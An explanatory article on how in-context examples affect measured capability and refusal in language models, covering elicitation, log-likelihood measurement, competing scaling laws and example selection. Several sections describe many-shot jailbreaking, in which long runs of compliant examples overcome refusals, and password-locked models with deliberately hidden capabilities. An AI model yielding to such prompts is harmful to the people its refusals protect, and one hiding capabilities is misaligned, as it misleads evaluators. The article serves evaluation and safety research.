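# In-context examples and the measurement of capability and refusal in language models

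## What in-context examples are, and what a test with them measures

An in-context example, or shot, is a worked question and answer that someone puts in a language model's prompt before the question they want answered. Examples usually change the model's answers without retraining, an effect researchers call in-context learning. The same model can do well or badly on the same questions depending on the examples that come before them, and a long enough run of examples can lead it to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. An evaluator therefore has to decide what to put in the prompt and work out what the resulting score measures.

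### Prompts, tokens and shots

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, further training on additional data turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions but declines some of them. After that the weights stay fixed, but a user can still change the prompt, which is the text the model receives before it answers.

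Models process text in tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, gives the length of a token as about 3.5 English characters. The context window is the number of tokens a model can draw on when it generates a response. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the response itself counts toward this limit, so the instructions, examples, question and answer must all fit within it together.

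Here is a harmless prompt with no examples, which makes it zero-shot:

```
Label the message by subject.

Message: My parcel arrived in a torn box.
Subject:
```

And the same prompt at three shots:

```
Label the message by subject.

Message: You charged my card twice.
Subject: billing

Message: I can't log in since the update.
Subject: account

Message: The courier went to the wrong house.
Subject: delivery

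Message: My parcel arrived in a torn box.
Subject:
```

"Damaged parcel" would be a sensible reply to the zero-shot version, but an automatic grader looking for "delivery" would mark it wrong. The three examples show that the answer should be one lower-case word, and what kind of word. They don't mention torn boxes, so the model still has to match the message to a label.

People call a prompt "few-shot" if it has a handful of examples and "many-shot" if it has dozens to hundreds. There is no exact cutoff, and the rough dividing line has moved as prompts have grown longer.

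### From a handful of examples to thousands

The standard reference for few-shot prompting is *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues tested the model with no examples, with one, and with as many as fit in its 2,048-token window, typically 10 to 100. They drew the examples at random from each task's training set and never updated the weights.

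The gains varied a lot. On two sets of factual questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 71.2% with the full few-shot prompt (TriviaQA), and from 14.4% to 41.5% (WebQuestions). A few dozen worked answers can hardly have supplied the facts needed for the WebQuestions gain, and Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's training data. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending to a story, examples made almost no difference (78.9% without them, 79.3% with them). Adding more examples usually improved scores, but not always. The gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores also tended to widen as models got larger.

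The 2,048-token window limited this work to few-shot prompts, but windows have since grown. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, lists a window of 4,000 tokens for GPT-3.5 Turbo in June 2023, 2 million for Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024 and 10 million for Llama 4 Scout in April 2025. It estimates that windows grew about 30-fold a year over that period, with a 90% interval from 10 to 50. The flagship models of 2026 have windows smaller than Llama 4 Scout's. Most current Claude models have a window of 1 million tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Each example in the prompt above takes about 15 tokens, so GPT-3 had room for about 130 examples and GPT-6 Astra has room for about 60,000.

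Extra examples do not always help. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) reports performance still rising past 2,000 examples, sometimes above that of models fine-tuned on thousands of examples from the same dataset. In *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (2024), Google's Gemini improved steadily with more examples on a dialogue task and on knowledge-heavy tasks, but not on two reasoning-heavy ones. A distinction that Zou, Khalifa and Wang draw in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) may explain the difference. They separate tasks where a model only needs to find the most similar example from tasks where it must take in all of them. The best of the 12 models they tested still performed well at 64,000 tokens on the first kind of task, but many models dropped sharply at only 16,000 on the second.

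The advertised context window limits how many examples fit, but it is a poor guide to how many the model can use. Epoch AI also estimated the input length at which each model would still score 80% on two long-context benchmarks, which test story comprehension and the retrieval of passages. The estimate was 464 tokens for Llama 4 Scout, which has a window of 10 million tokens. It was about 877,000 tokens for the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has a window of 1 million, although that figure is extrapolated beyond the lengths that one of the benchmarks covers. Models have improved since, but Anthropic still warns its customers that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows.

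### Exhibiting a capability and possessing it

GPT-3's score on WebQuestions can rise by 27 points without any change to the model, so its zero-shot score did not measure what it could do. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A system exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it does so under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the capability.

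Their example is translating single words from French to English. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable because the prompt gives it no information about French. Including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not reasonable, because a model could score well by looking words up.

In-context examples can fall on either side of this line. Three translated words are close to the translator instruction, since they show the model what form the answer takes, while ten thousand are a dictionary in which it can look the answer up. No particular number of shots marks the change, which seems to depend on whether the examples contain what the model is being tested on. For single-word translation, an evaluator can check this by keeping the test words out of the examples. If the score still rises, lookup does not explain the gain. That check is weaker where the task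 follows a rule, because enough examples may teach the model the rule, and the test then measures how well it learns from a prompt. Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that leave open whether a model learns a task from its examples or recognises one from training. The difference matters a good deal for a zero-shot deployment, where the user will not supply examples.

Under this definition, one reasonable prompt that works shows that a model has a capability, but no number of failed prompts shows that it lacks one, because an untried prompt might succeed. Greenblatt and colleagues say a capability is hidden from a developer or auditor who does not know the prompt that brings it out. They built models with capabilities deliberately hidden behind a password to test which methods recover them. Capabilities can also become hidden by accident. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding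 by Perez and colleagues that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

The definition also covers only abilities that prompting can bring out. It leaves out those that would take a little fine-tuning, which matters if users can download the weights.

Official guidance uses much the same idea but calls it elicitation, the work done to make a model show the ability it has. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that default settings can hide a capability and that an elicitation process can overfit. The document comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It also makes the choice of prompt depend on the purpose of the test. Evaluators who want to know how well a specific prompt works on different models should hold the prompt constant.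 If they want to know what a model is capable of, they have to find conditions under which it performs well, and a prompt that suits the model badly is little help.

### Why an answer can be missing

A model that scores zero on a question may be unable to do the task, may have misread what was wanted, like the model that wrote "damaged parcel", or may have refused, meaning that it declined the request without attempting the task. These causes call for different conclusions, and in-context examples can affect each of them, but a grader that records only right and wrong gives them all the same mark.

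Misreading of the task is best documented in the GPT-3 results. In the LAMBADA test, the model has to supply the last word of a passage. A plain language model has no way to tell that exactly one word should follow, so it gives some probability to valid but longer continuations. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages with a blank at the end and put completed ones in front. Accuracy rose from 76.2% with no examples to 86.4% with several. With a single example it fell to 72.5%, perhaps because the models need several examples to pick up the pattern, and for the smallest model even the few-shot version lowered accuracy by almost 20%. The gain can't be attributed entirely to the examples, because the zero-shot runs used a different format, but nothing in the examples could have made GPT-3 better at following a story.

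If the model lacks an ability, examples can supply it, as the dictionary does. The score then goes up, but the evaluator learns little about what the model could do without the examples.

Refusal is a different case, because the model may have had the ability all along. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) studies a technique that overcomes a model's refusals with a long prompt of examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. If the model had refused those requests in a zero-shot test, it would have scored low, and someone who saw only the score might have concluded that the model was harmless because it lacked the ability.

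When the aim is to find the upper bound of a capability, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science allows evaluators to adjust prompts over successive runs to reduce refusals or improve task comprehension, provided that they document what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. This record is useful because one revision may both fix the format and stop the refusals, and evaluators then cannot tell from the higher score which problem had been lowering it. Counting refusals separately from failed attempts, from the first run onward, avoids much of this ambiguity.

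### Sampled rates and negative log-likelihood

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the software draws from them, with a setting called temperature that controls how random the draw is. Anthropic notes that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at temperature zero. A single response is therefore one draw, and evaluators have two main ways of measuring the probabilities behind it.

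The direct measure is a sampled response rate, for which the evaluator collects many responses and counts the share that are correct, that refuse, or that comply. This rate is close to what users will see, and it covers every wording the model might choose. But it needs a reliable grader, and it usually misses rare behaviour. If adding examples raises the rate of a certain response from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, a sample of 100 responses has a 99% chance of containing no cases before the change and a 90% chance after it, so the evaluator would most likely report 0% both times.

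The other measure is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular answer. A lower NLL means a more likely answer. If an answer has a probability of 1%, its NLL is −ln(0.01), or about 4.61. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its NLL is the sum of the tokens' NLLs. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 give 0.69 + 3.91, or about 4.61 again. A tenfold rise in probability always lowers the NLL by 2.30, however unlikely the answer was to begin with. In the case above, the NLL would fall from 9.21 to 6.91, and the evaluator could measure that change without waiting for the response to appear in a sample. Anil and colleagues used log-probabilities for this reason when they studied how the effect of examples grows with their number, which it does according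 to a power law.

For a prompt with *n* examples, their measure is the average of

−log P(a\* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q\*)

where each q and a before the last question is an example, q\* is the question under test and a\* is the answer whose probability they want. The average runs over many draws of examples and test questions.

The NLL measures the probability of one wording, so a long answer can have a tiny probability even when the model would nearly always convey the same content in other words. Two hundred tokens at 90% each have a joint probability of less than one in a billion. This is why Brown and colleagues mostly compared likelihoods per token when they scored multiple-choice questions. Converting an NLL averaged across questions back into a rate can also give a badly wrong estimate of how often the behaviour occurs. If the model gives the target answer a probability of 50% on one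 question and 0.01% on another, sampling would produce it about a quarter of the time, but the average NLL of 4.95 corresponds to a probability of 0.7%.

Brown and colleagues report both accuracy and perplexity on LAMBADA. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average NLL. It fell from 3.00 with no examples to 1.92 with the few-shot prompt, so the average NLL fell from 1.10 to 0.65. Accuracy also improved. With one example, both measures were worse than with none. Neither measure alone shows whether the examples corrected a misreading of the task or gave the model an ability it lacked.

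Whether an evaluator reads log-probabilities or samples responses often depends on what access the model allows. Anil and colleagues left Google DeepMind's models out of one comparison because those models did not support the log-probability readings it needed. For such a model, the evaluator has to rely on samples, and the number of samples limits what the test can rule out. If none of 100 independent responses shows the behavior being tested, the result is still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of about 3%.

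## Why behaviour changes as examples are added

Each example added to a prompt usually shifts the probability of the target answer a little. If evaluators knew how these shifts add up, they could test a model with 20 examples and predict its behaviour with 500. Several formulas fit the measurements about equally well but can give very different predictions beyond the measured range. Researchers also disagree about what happens inside the model to cause these shifts.

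### The power law

Anil and colleagues describe the average NLL of the target answer after *n* examples with a power law:

NLL(n) = C n^(−a) + F

C is the intercept and sets the starting level, so the NLL with one example is C + F. The exponent, a, sets how fast further examples reduce the NLL. F is a floor that the NLL approaches as the prompt grows. If F is zero, the curve is a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes, and a positive F makes it flatten out.

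This example uses invented numbers to show how much the two main parameters, C and a, matter. If F is zero, the number of examples needed to bring the NLL down to 1, which for a single answer is a probability of about 37%, is n = C^(1/a).

- With C = 8 and a = 0.5, it takes 8², or 64 examples.
- With C = 16 and a = 0.5, it takes 16², or 256.
- With C = 8 and a = 0.25, it takes 8⁴, or 4,096.

At an exponent of 0.5, doubling the intercept therefore quadruples the number of examples needed, while halving the exponent squares it. This difference matters because safety training, in the tests by Anil and colleagues, raised the intercept but did not lower the exponent. Even 4,096 examples, at 15 tokens each like the customer messages in the first section, take up only about 61,000 tokens, which is not many by current standards.

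Anil and colleagues measured the curve by running the model over long prompts of question–answer pairs and recording the NLL of every answer. Each answer in a prompt follows a different number of examples (the tenth follows nine), so a single pass gives the NLL at every example count in that prompt.

After finding the power law in many-shot jailbreaking, Anil and colleagues checked whether it also appears in tasks unrelated to harm. They tested the base model for Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on six datasets, including TriviaQA (general knowledge), LogiQA (logical reasoning) and CommonsenseQA, and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) again followed power laws. They take this as some evidence that jailbreaking with examples works by the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. The evidence is fairly weak, since power laws turn up in many measurements of language models, and two processes can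 follow the same curve for different reasons.

The effect of model size is less clear. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents on many tasks, so they learned faster from the prompt. But Anil and colleagues also fitted a formula to an older family of models with up to 52 billion weights, in which every model has the same exponent and size affects only the floor. It fitted well on TruthfulQA and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but not on a set of personality questions. An exponent fitted on a small model therefore may not hold for a larger one.

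The power law also has nothing useful to offer at zero examples, where n^(−a) is infinite, so the zero-shot baseline does not lie on the curve. Anil and colleagues propose a bounded version for this reason:

NLL(n) = C (1 + n/m)^(−a) + F

This function has an additional parameter, m. It equals C + F when n is zero and stays nearly flat until n is comparable to m. It fitted the data better for small numbers of examples, though they acknowledge that the extra parameter alone could explain the improvement.

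### Induction heads and a possible origin for the power law

Anil and colleagues also tried to explain why the curve is a power law. Current language models are transformers, networks with many layers. Attention heads in these layers let each token draw information from earlier tokens, in shares that add up to one. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "parcel arrived" appeared earlier in the text and "parcel" appears again, the head finds the token that followed "parcel" last time and makes "arrived" more likely.

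Their toy model generalises this. In the model, early layers gather the information in each example at its last token. One head then attends equally to those last tokens and passes their average to the question, and the remaining layers turn that average into an answer.

The average of *n* randomly chosen examples differs from the true average by an amount that typically shrinks as 1/√n. These errors go in all directions, so their effects on the answer's probability cancel out to a first approximation. The remaining effect depends on the squared error, which shrinks as 1/n. The expected probability therefore approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of 1. Anil and colleagues found that the same exponent also arises because the head gives some attention to the marker that opens the text, and the marker's share falls roughly as 1/n as examples are added.

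However, the toy model gives an exponent of 1 for every network, while the measured exponents rose with model size. Anil and colleagues left testing these mechanisms to future work. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) argue that the toy model can't be the real mechanism, because formulas that level off for both few and many examples fit real models better than the plain power law does. This conclusion seems too strong. The toy derivation is an approximation for large *n*, so a poor fit at small *n* does not refute it, and most of the differences in fit that they measured on real models were not statistically significant.

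### The Bayesian law

Arora and colleagues instead start from the idea that a model learns many tasks in training, and that the examples in a prompt are evidence about which one it now faces. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for updating on evidence, so it should also give the shape of the curve that behaviour follows as examples are added.

Take two hypotheses: the examples come from the target task, or they come from some other task. Before any examples, the target has a prior probability r and the alternative has 1 − r. An answer of the kind shown in the examples has probability p under the target task and a lower probability q under the alternative. If the examples are independent, their probabilities multiply, and Bayes' theorem gives the odds after *n* of them:

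odds = r/(1 − r) × (p/q)^n

Each example multiplies the odds by the same factor, p/q. The predicted probability of the next answer is an average of p and q, weighted by each hypothesis's updated probability.

Real examples run over several tokens and differ in how informative they are, so Arora and colleagues multiply *n* by an efficiency, e, which they estimate from the data. (They write it as K, the letter that Anil and colleagues use for the floor.) With that change, the law for two hypotheses is:

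P(n) = [r p^(en+1) + (1 − r) q^(en+1)] / [r p^(en) + (1 − r) q^(en)]

Now let r = 0.001, p = 0.9, q = 0.3 and e = 0.1. The log odds start at ln(0.001/0.999), or −6.91, and each example adds 0.1 × ln 3, or 0.110. The two hypotheses become equally likely when the log odds reach zero, after 6.91/0.110, or about 63 examples. With a prior of one in a million, the log odds start at −13.82, and the hypotheses become equally likely after about 126 examples.

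| Examples | Probability of the target answer, prior 0.001 | Probability of the target answer, prior 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.1% | 30.0% |
| 30 | 31.6% | 30.0% |
| 63 | 60.2% | 30.1% |
| 100 | 89.0% | 33.3% |
| 126 | 89.9% | 60.4% |
| 160 | 90.0% | 88.6% |

The probability of the target answer starts near 30% because the alternative task also produces that answer 30% of the time. It barely moves for dozens of examples, then climbs quickly and levels off just under 90%. A smaller prior delays the climb without changing its steepness.

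Arora and colleagues' proof is exact only if all the examples are identical. Their general version covers any number of tasks, M, and needs M² + M parameters, not counting the efficiency, because every task assigns its own probability to examples from every other task. They cut this to 3M + 1, including the efficiency, by making many of those probabilities equal, compared with 3M for the plain power law.

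### Why the two laws forecast differently

Under the Bayesian law, reducing the prior by a given factor adds a fixed number of examples to the total needed. In the case above, each thousandfold reduction adds about 63. Under the power law, a higher starting level multiplies the number needed. If a developer has made a behaviour much rarer in zero-shot tests, the two laws therefore predict different numbers of examples to bring it back.

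The power law and the Bayesian law also differ in when most of the change happens. On linear axes, a power law falls fastest at the start, then ever more slowly. The Bayesian law with a small prior barely changes at first, so early results give hardly any sign of what comes later.

Suppose that the Bayesian law with the 0.001 prior is true and an evaluator stops at 30 examples, when the probability has risen only from 30.1% to 31.6%. A power law with no floor, drawn through the results at one and 30 examples, has an exponent of 0.012 and predicts 32% at 100 examples, but the true figure is 89%. A positive floor would make the prediction even lower. Conversely, a Bayesian law fitted to a curve that is really a power law will tend to level off too early.

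Averaging over test questions makes it harder to tell which law is right. If the questions differ in their priors, each curve climbs suddenly at a different point, but the average rises gradually. An evaluator who cares about abrupt changes on individual questions therefore has to look at the questions separately.

### Testing the laws on synthetic data

Arora and colleagues first compared the laws on small models they had trained themselves. The training data came in equal shares from five hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that produce sequences of symbols. They then gave the trained models a series of short sequences, all from one of the five processes, and measured how the probability of the correct last symbol rose as the number of sequences grew. The models had between one and 16 layers, and only those with at least three learned from the examples.

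They tested the power law, its bounded version, the Bayesian law, and a logistic law, which is an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of *n*. They fitted each law to the whole curve, and separately to the first 5% to check its forecast for the remaining 95%. They repeated the forecast from larger portions. The errors in the table are fractions of the average probability, so 0.05 is a typical error of about 5% of that average. The last column averages their results for five model sizes.

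| Law | Fit to the whole curve | Forecast from the first 5% | Forecast from the first 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.042 |
| Bounded power | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.057 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.061 |
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.044 |

The laws fit the whole curve almost equally well. The logistic law did best, with 0.0268 against 0.0279 for the Bayesian law. A close fit to existing data is therefore a poor reason to trust one law's forecast over another's.

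The Bayesian law gave the best forecast from the first 5%, but the power law's average error was slightly lower at 10%, 20% and 50%. The Bayesian law's lead at 5% was partly due to the cut in its parameters. With all its original parameters, it had a forecast error of 0.182, the highest of any law in the test.

The fitted parameters provide better support for the Bayesian account. The priors were noisy but roughly equal across the five processes, which matches the training data, and the efficiency rose when the examples were longer and so more informative. But this test suits the Bayesian law unusually well, because the training data came from a few separate processes and the researchers knew how many, whereas ordinary text does not divide so neatly into tasks.

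On real models, the four laws fitted almost equally well. Arora and colleagues fitted them to seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. The average errors were 0.160 for the logistic law, 0.163 for the Bayesian, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the power law. On LogiQA, no two laws differed by more than 0.003 on any model. The averages are much higher than on synthetic data, mostly because of one set of harmful requests that every law fitted badly. These fits used the whole curve, so they don't show which law would have forecast a real model best from its first few examples.

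The fitted efficiencies also varied widely between tasks. For the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, they ranged from 0.026 on one set of personality questions to 1.54 on LogiQA, so an efficiency estimated on one task is little help in predicting the efficiency on another. Arora and colleagues conclude that real models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning, but they do not claim to have proved that the models are Bayesian learners, because laws with no Bayesian basis fit equally well.

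### A law that combines the two

More recent work tries to join the accounts. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, keep the prior and the odds of the Bayesian law but let each new example count for less than the one before:

log odds(n) = b + g n^(1−a)

Here b is the log odds before any examples, g is the strength of the evidence, and a is a discount. If a is zero, every example counts the same and the formula behaves like the Bayesian law. The target behaviour becomes more likely than its alternative at n = (−b/g)^(1/(1−a)) examples.

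With the discount applied and b = −6.91, g = 0.87 and a = 0.5, the behaviours become equally likely at about 63 examples, as before. With a prior of one in a million, they become equally likely at about 252, compared with 126 under the Bayesian law. If the discount is real, making a behaviour rarer increases the number of examples needed by more than the Bayesian law implies.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with yes/no questions about whether the model agrees with statements typical of a certain persona. Each prompt contained between 0 and 128 examples, all answered as the persona would answer. They chose personas that the model was unlikely to adopt without examples but could adopt within 128. As examples were added, the measured probabilities followed the predicted S-shape, changing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off.

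They combined this with activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. In the formula, steering adds a constant to the log odds, just as a different prior would, so it should shift the whole curve left or right. It did so within a moderate range, but very strong steering pushed the answers towards chance. This is better evidence for the Bayesian account than a close fit alone, because the formula predicts how two different interventions should combine.

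On data held out from the fit, the correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.97 for the point at which the behaviours become equally likely. Results were similar for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B, though the 70B model began to match the personas after only a few examples. The formula also worked on a task without personas, in which the examples swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences, with a correlation of 0.96.

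However, Bigelow and colleagues held out some steering strengths when fitting the formula, but included the full range of example counts. The high correlations therefore show that the formula can predict the curve for a new steering strength, but not that it can use results from 10 examples to forecast the result at 100, which is what an evaluator usually needs. The formula also describes averages over many prompts better than individual prompts, and all four models are much smaller than the leading models of 2026.

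The derivation also has a gap. It takes the discount from the power law for the NLL, but the resulting curve is not a power law, because its NLL falls faster than any power of *n* for large *n*. The discount is included to fit the data. An ideal Bayesian learner would count every independent example in full, and the formula does not explain why language models don't.

### Examples as implicit fine-tuning

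The Bayesian account treats the examples as evidence about which task the model faces, while a rival account treats them as training data. Fine-tuning uses gradient descent to adjust a model's weights slightly for each training example, in the direction that makes the desired answer more likely. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a prompt full of examples has the same effect as fine-tuning on them, except that the effect disappears when the prompt ends.

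Their evidence comes from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They kept one harmful question fixed, put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 examples of compliance in front of it, and recorded the activations at the last token. They then plotted these activations along the two directions in which activations vary most across a separate set of harmful and benign prompts. The activations lay among those of harmful prompts with one example, moved closer to those of benign prompts with each increase, and lay among them with 16.

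The activations do drift in that projection, but it covers only two directions out of thousands, so it can't show how they moved in the rest of the space or whether they moved in a straight line. The drift also fits the Bayesian account, in which each example makes the target behaviour more probable and the activations should move steadily to match. To tell the two accounts apart, someone would have to fine-tune the model on the same examples and check whether the activations move as far, and in the same direction, as they do with the prompt.

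Chen and colleagues also say that they prove the equivalence mathematically. One part of their argument defines the activations after N examples as those the model would have if its weights had taken a small gradient step on the examples. It then expands this expression to first order, keeping only the part proportional to the step. The result correctly describes what a small gradient step does to activations, but it can't establish that examples in a prompt act like such a step, because the definition already assumes that they do.

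The formula also does not easily account for the growth of the effect as examples are added, which the theory was meant to explain. The step it predicts is an average of the N gradients. If the examples are alike, the average over 16 of them is about the same as the gradient from one, so the predicted shift does not grow. It would grow if the step size increased with N, but nothing in the derivation implies that it does.

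The other part of the argument borrows a result from Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*. In a transformer, an attention layer feeds a small network whose first operation is to multiply its input by a weight matrix, W. Let A(x) be the output of attention for the question alone, and A(E, x) its output when the examples E come first. Now change the weights by

ΔW = W [A(E, x) − A(x)] A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

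and remove the examples. Multiplying ΔW by A(x) gives W [A(E, x) − A(x)], which is exactly the contribution the examples had made, so the output is the same as before.

For example, let W = (2, 3), A(x) = (1, 0) and A(E, x) = (1, 1). The output is 5 with the examples and 2 without them. The formula gives ΔW = (3, 0), so the new weights are (5, 3), which produce 5 from the question alone.

This identity is exact, but it holds for any prompt and any weights, including a nonsense prompt and an untrained model. It therefore can't by itself explain why useful examples help. The weight change ΔW also varies with the question, even when the examples stay the same, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for every question.

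Dherin and colleagues show that one can write the successive changes as gradient descent steps, but they point out that this is true of any sequence of changes, because one can always choose a loss function that makes it true. They derive a true training step, one that reduces the squared error on the examples, only for a simplified form of attention with weights chosen for the purpose. This proves that a network of this kind could carry out gradient descent on its prompt. They also compared the implicit changes with real fine-tuning in transformers trained on linear functions, and take the result as evidence that standard attention also follows an objective related to the task.

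*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the identity to more general transformer blocks but leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work. Until someone does that analysis, the fine-tuning account does not give evaluators a curve to fit or a way to predict how many examples it takes to change a model's answer.

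## Choosing examples for a capability test, and their effect on the score

Evaluators who add examples to a capability test have to choose how many to use, which ones, and in what order and layout. Each choice can change the score by several points, and some by tens of points. Evaluators have to test the prompt without examples first, because they measure every later gain against that score.

### The baseline prompt

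A weak baseline makes examples look more useful than they are. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. (CoT stands for chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning.) The model scored 67.3% when the prompt contained only the problem, and up to 80.3% when it also contained worked solutions from the dataset. It scored 81.4% without examples when its response began with "Let's think step by step". The examples therefore raised the score by up to 13 points over the first baseline, but gave no gain over the second.

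The baseline prompt for a capability test should therefore include the task, a request for step-by-step reasoning where needed, and instructions for writing the final answer. The evaluator then keeps this prompt, the temperature, the response length limit and the grader the same, and changes only the examples. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) follows this practice with models that read both images and text, using the same instructions at 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 shots.

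Fixing the prompt makes runs comparable, but another reasonable prompt might have given a different result. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, notes that rerunning one template only tests whether the computation repeats. Evaluators have to vary the wording, the order of the answers or the examples to find out whether the measurement is robust.

### Keeping examples and test questions apart

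Examples should come from a different part of the dataset than the test questions. Evaluators should compare prompts on a third part, the development set, and use the test set only to score the prompt they have already chosen.

If the examples include a test question or a close variant of one, the model can copy the answer. Accuracy will then be much higher on questions that have a near match in the prompt than on the rest.

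Evaluators can also leak the test set by trying many prompts on it and reporting the best. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Order Matters* that reordering the same examples changes accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. With that much variation, the best of ten orders will typically score about 3 points above their average, and part of this lead is luck that won't carry over to new questions.

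A development set does not need to be large to pick a good order. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, about 250 questions were enough. For classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders on the development set gave over 98% of the accuracy of the best order on the test set.

### How many examples

Examples help most when they contain something the model could not have worked out from the question. Labels are the clearest case. Banking77, a dataset of customer messages to a bank, has 77 categories, and a model can't guess how the dataset's creators distinguished between similar categories. Showing each label once takes 77 examples. Zou and colleagues found that accuracy on classification tasks rose steadily as they added examples, up to 64,000 tokens. The gains slowed on summarisation and varied unpredictably from model to model on science and symbolic reasoning.

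*Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026) reports that gains on Banking77, a classification dataset, also diminish after a moderate number of examples per label. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) tested translation into languages with little training data, where one would expect examples to be especially valuable. Most of the improvement came within the first 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of examples. Scores then levelled off, and fell as the prompt approached the 1-million-token limit.

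Large numbers of examples do little to raise scores on mathematics and science questions, which models have been trained on extensively. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) compared few-shot prompts with prompts containing 400 examples on two mathematics benchmarks and 250 examples on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The longer prompts did not improve scores and sometimes lowered them, partly because the model made more formatting mistakes. On algebra tasks, *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025) found that the scores of Gemini models levelled off at around 10 examples and in most cases declined beyond 50.

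A flat curve may also reflect the model rather than the task. *MachineLearningML* (2025) describes a model given extra pretraining in learning from examples. On prediction tasks using tables of data, its accuracy rose by over 15% as the number of examples increased from 8 to 512. On the same tasks, GPT-5-mini gained about 4.7% and o3-mini about 1.8%, and o3-mini's accuracy fell between 64 and 512 examples. The later examples evidently contained helpful information that o3-mini could not use.

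A few examples can have very different effects on different models. In *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025), a test on images from materials science, 16 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of questions from 52.17% to 73.52%. Gemini 1.5 Pro's results were inconsistent and sometimes got worse with more examples, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy dropped notably. Testing all three models only with 16 examples would have overstated GPT-4o's lead over models that did better without examples than with them.

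### Which examples

The simplest method is to draw examples at random from the training data. The main alternative is retrieval, which searches that data for the examples most similar to each test question. *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* (2025) compares the two on seven reasoning datasets. In one set of results, random examples beat similar ones on six datasets and matched them on the other. On four datasets, similar examples did worse than a zero-shot prompt that asked for reasoning. On one dataset, though, accuracy rose from 41.8% zero-shot to 76.0% with random examples. The paper's own method, which also uses examples the model got wrong, did better than all of these.

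Retrieval also changes what the test measures, because each question comes with its own prompt and the examples may reveal much of the answer. Retrieval is appropriate if the deployed system will also retrieve examples. Otherwise, drawing examples at random is the safer default, provided the evaluator repeats the draw several times.

How examples are selected matters less in long prompts. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) tested selection methods on 18 datasets and concluded that collecting enough examples to fill the context window had become the harder problem. Where a dataset had too few, generating more improved performance by 5%. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* found that retrieval works very well in short prompts but that its advantage shrinks as more examples are added.

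### The order of the examples

*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021) drew attention to the effect of example order by testing GPT-2 and GPT-3 on all 24 arrangements of four examples, and accuracy varied widely between arrangements. Larger models did somewhat better, but for some tasks the problem remained even in models with billions of weights.

Li and colleagues compared how the order and selection of examples affect accuracy. For each task, they drew ten sets of examples and ran each set in ten orders on 500 test questions. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 1.97 points between orders of the same set and 2.25 points between sets in the same order, so reshuffling the examples changed accuracy almost as much as replacing them. The two effects were nearly equal on classification tasks, while selection had about a 46% larger effect than order on tasks with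 free-form answers. Most of the models were small, but the tests included GPT-5-nano, for which order had a larger effect (2.34 points) than selection (1.98).

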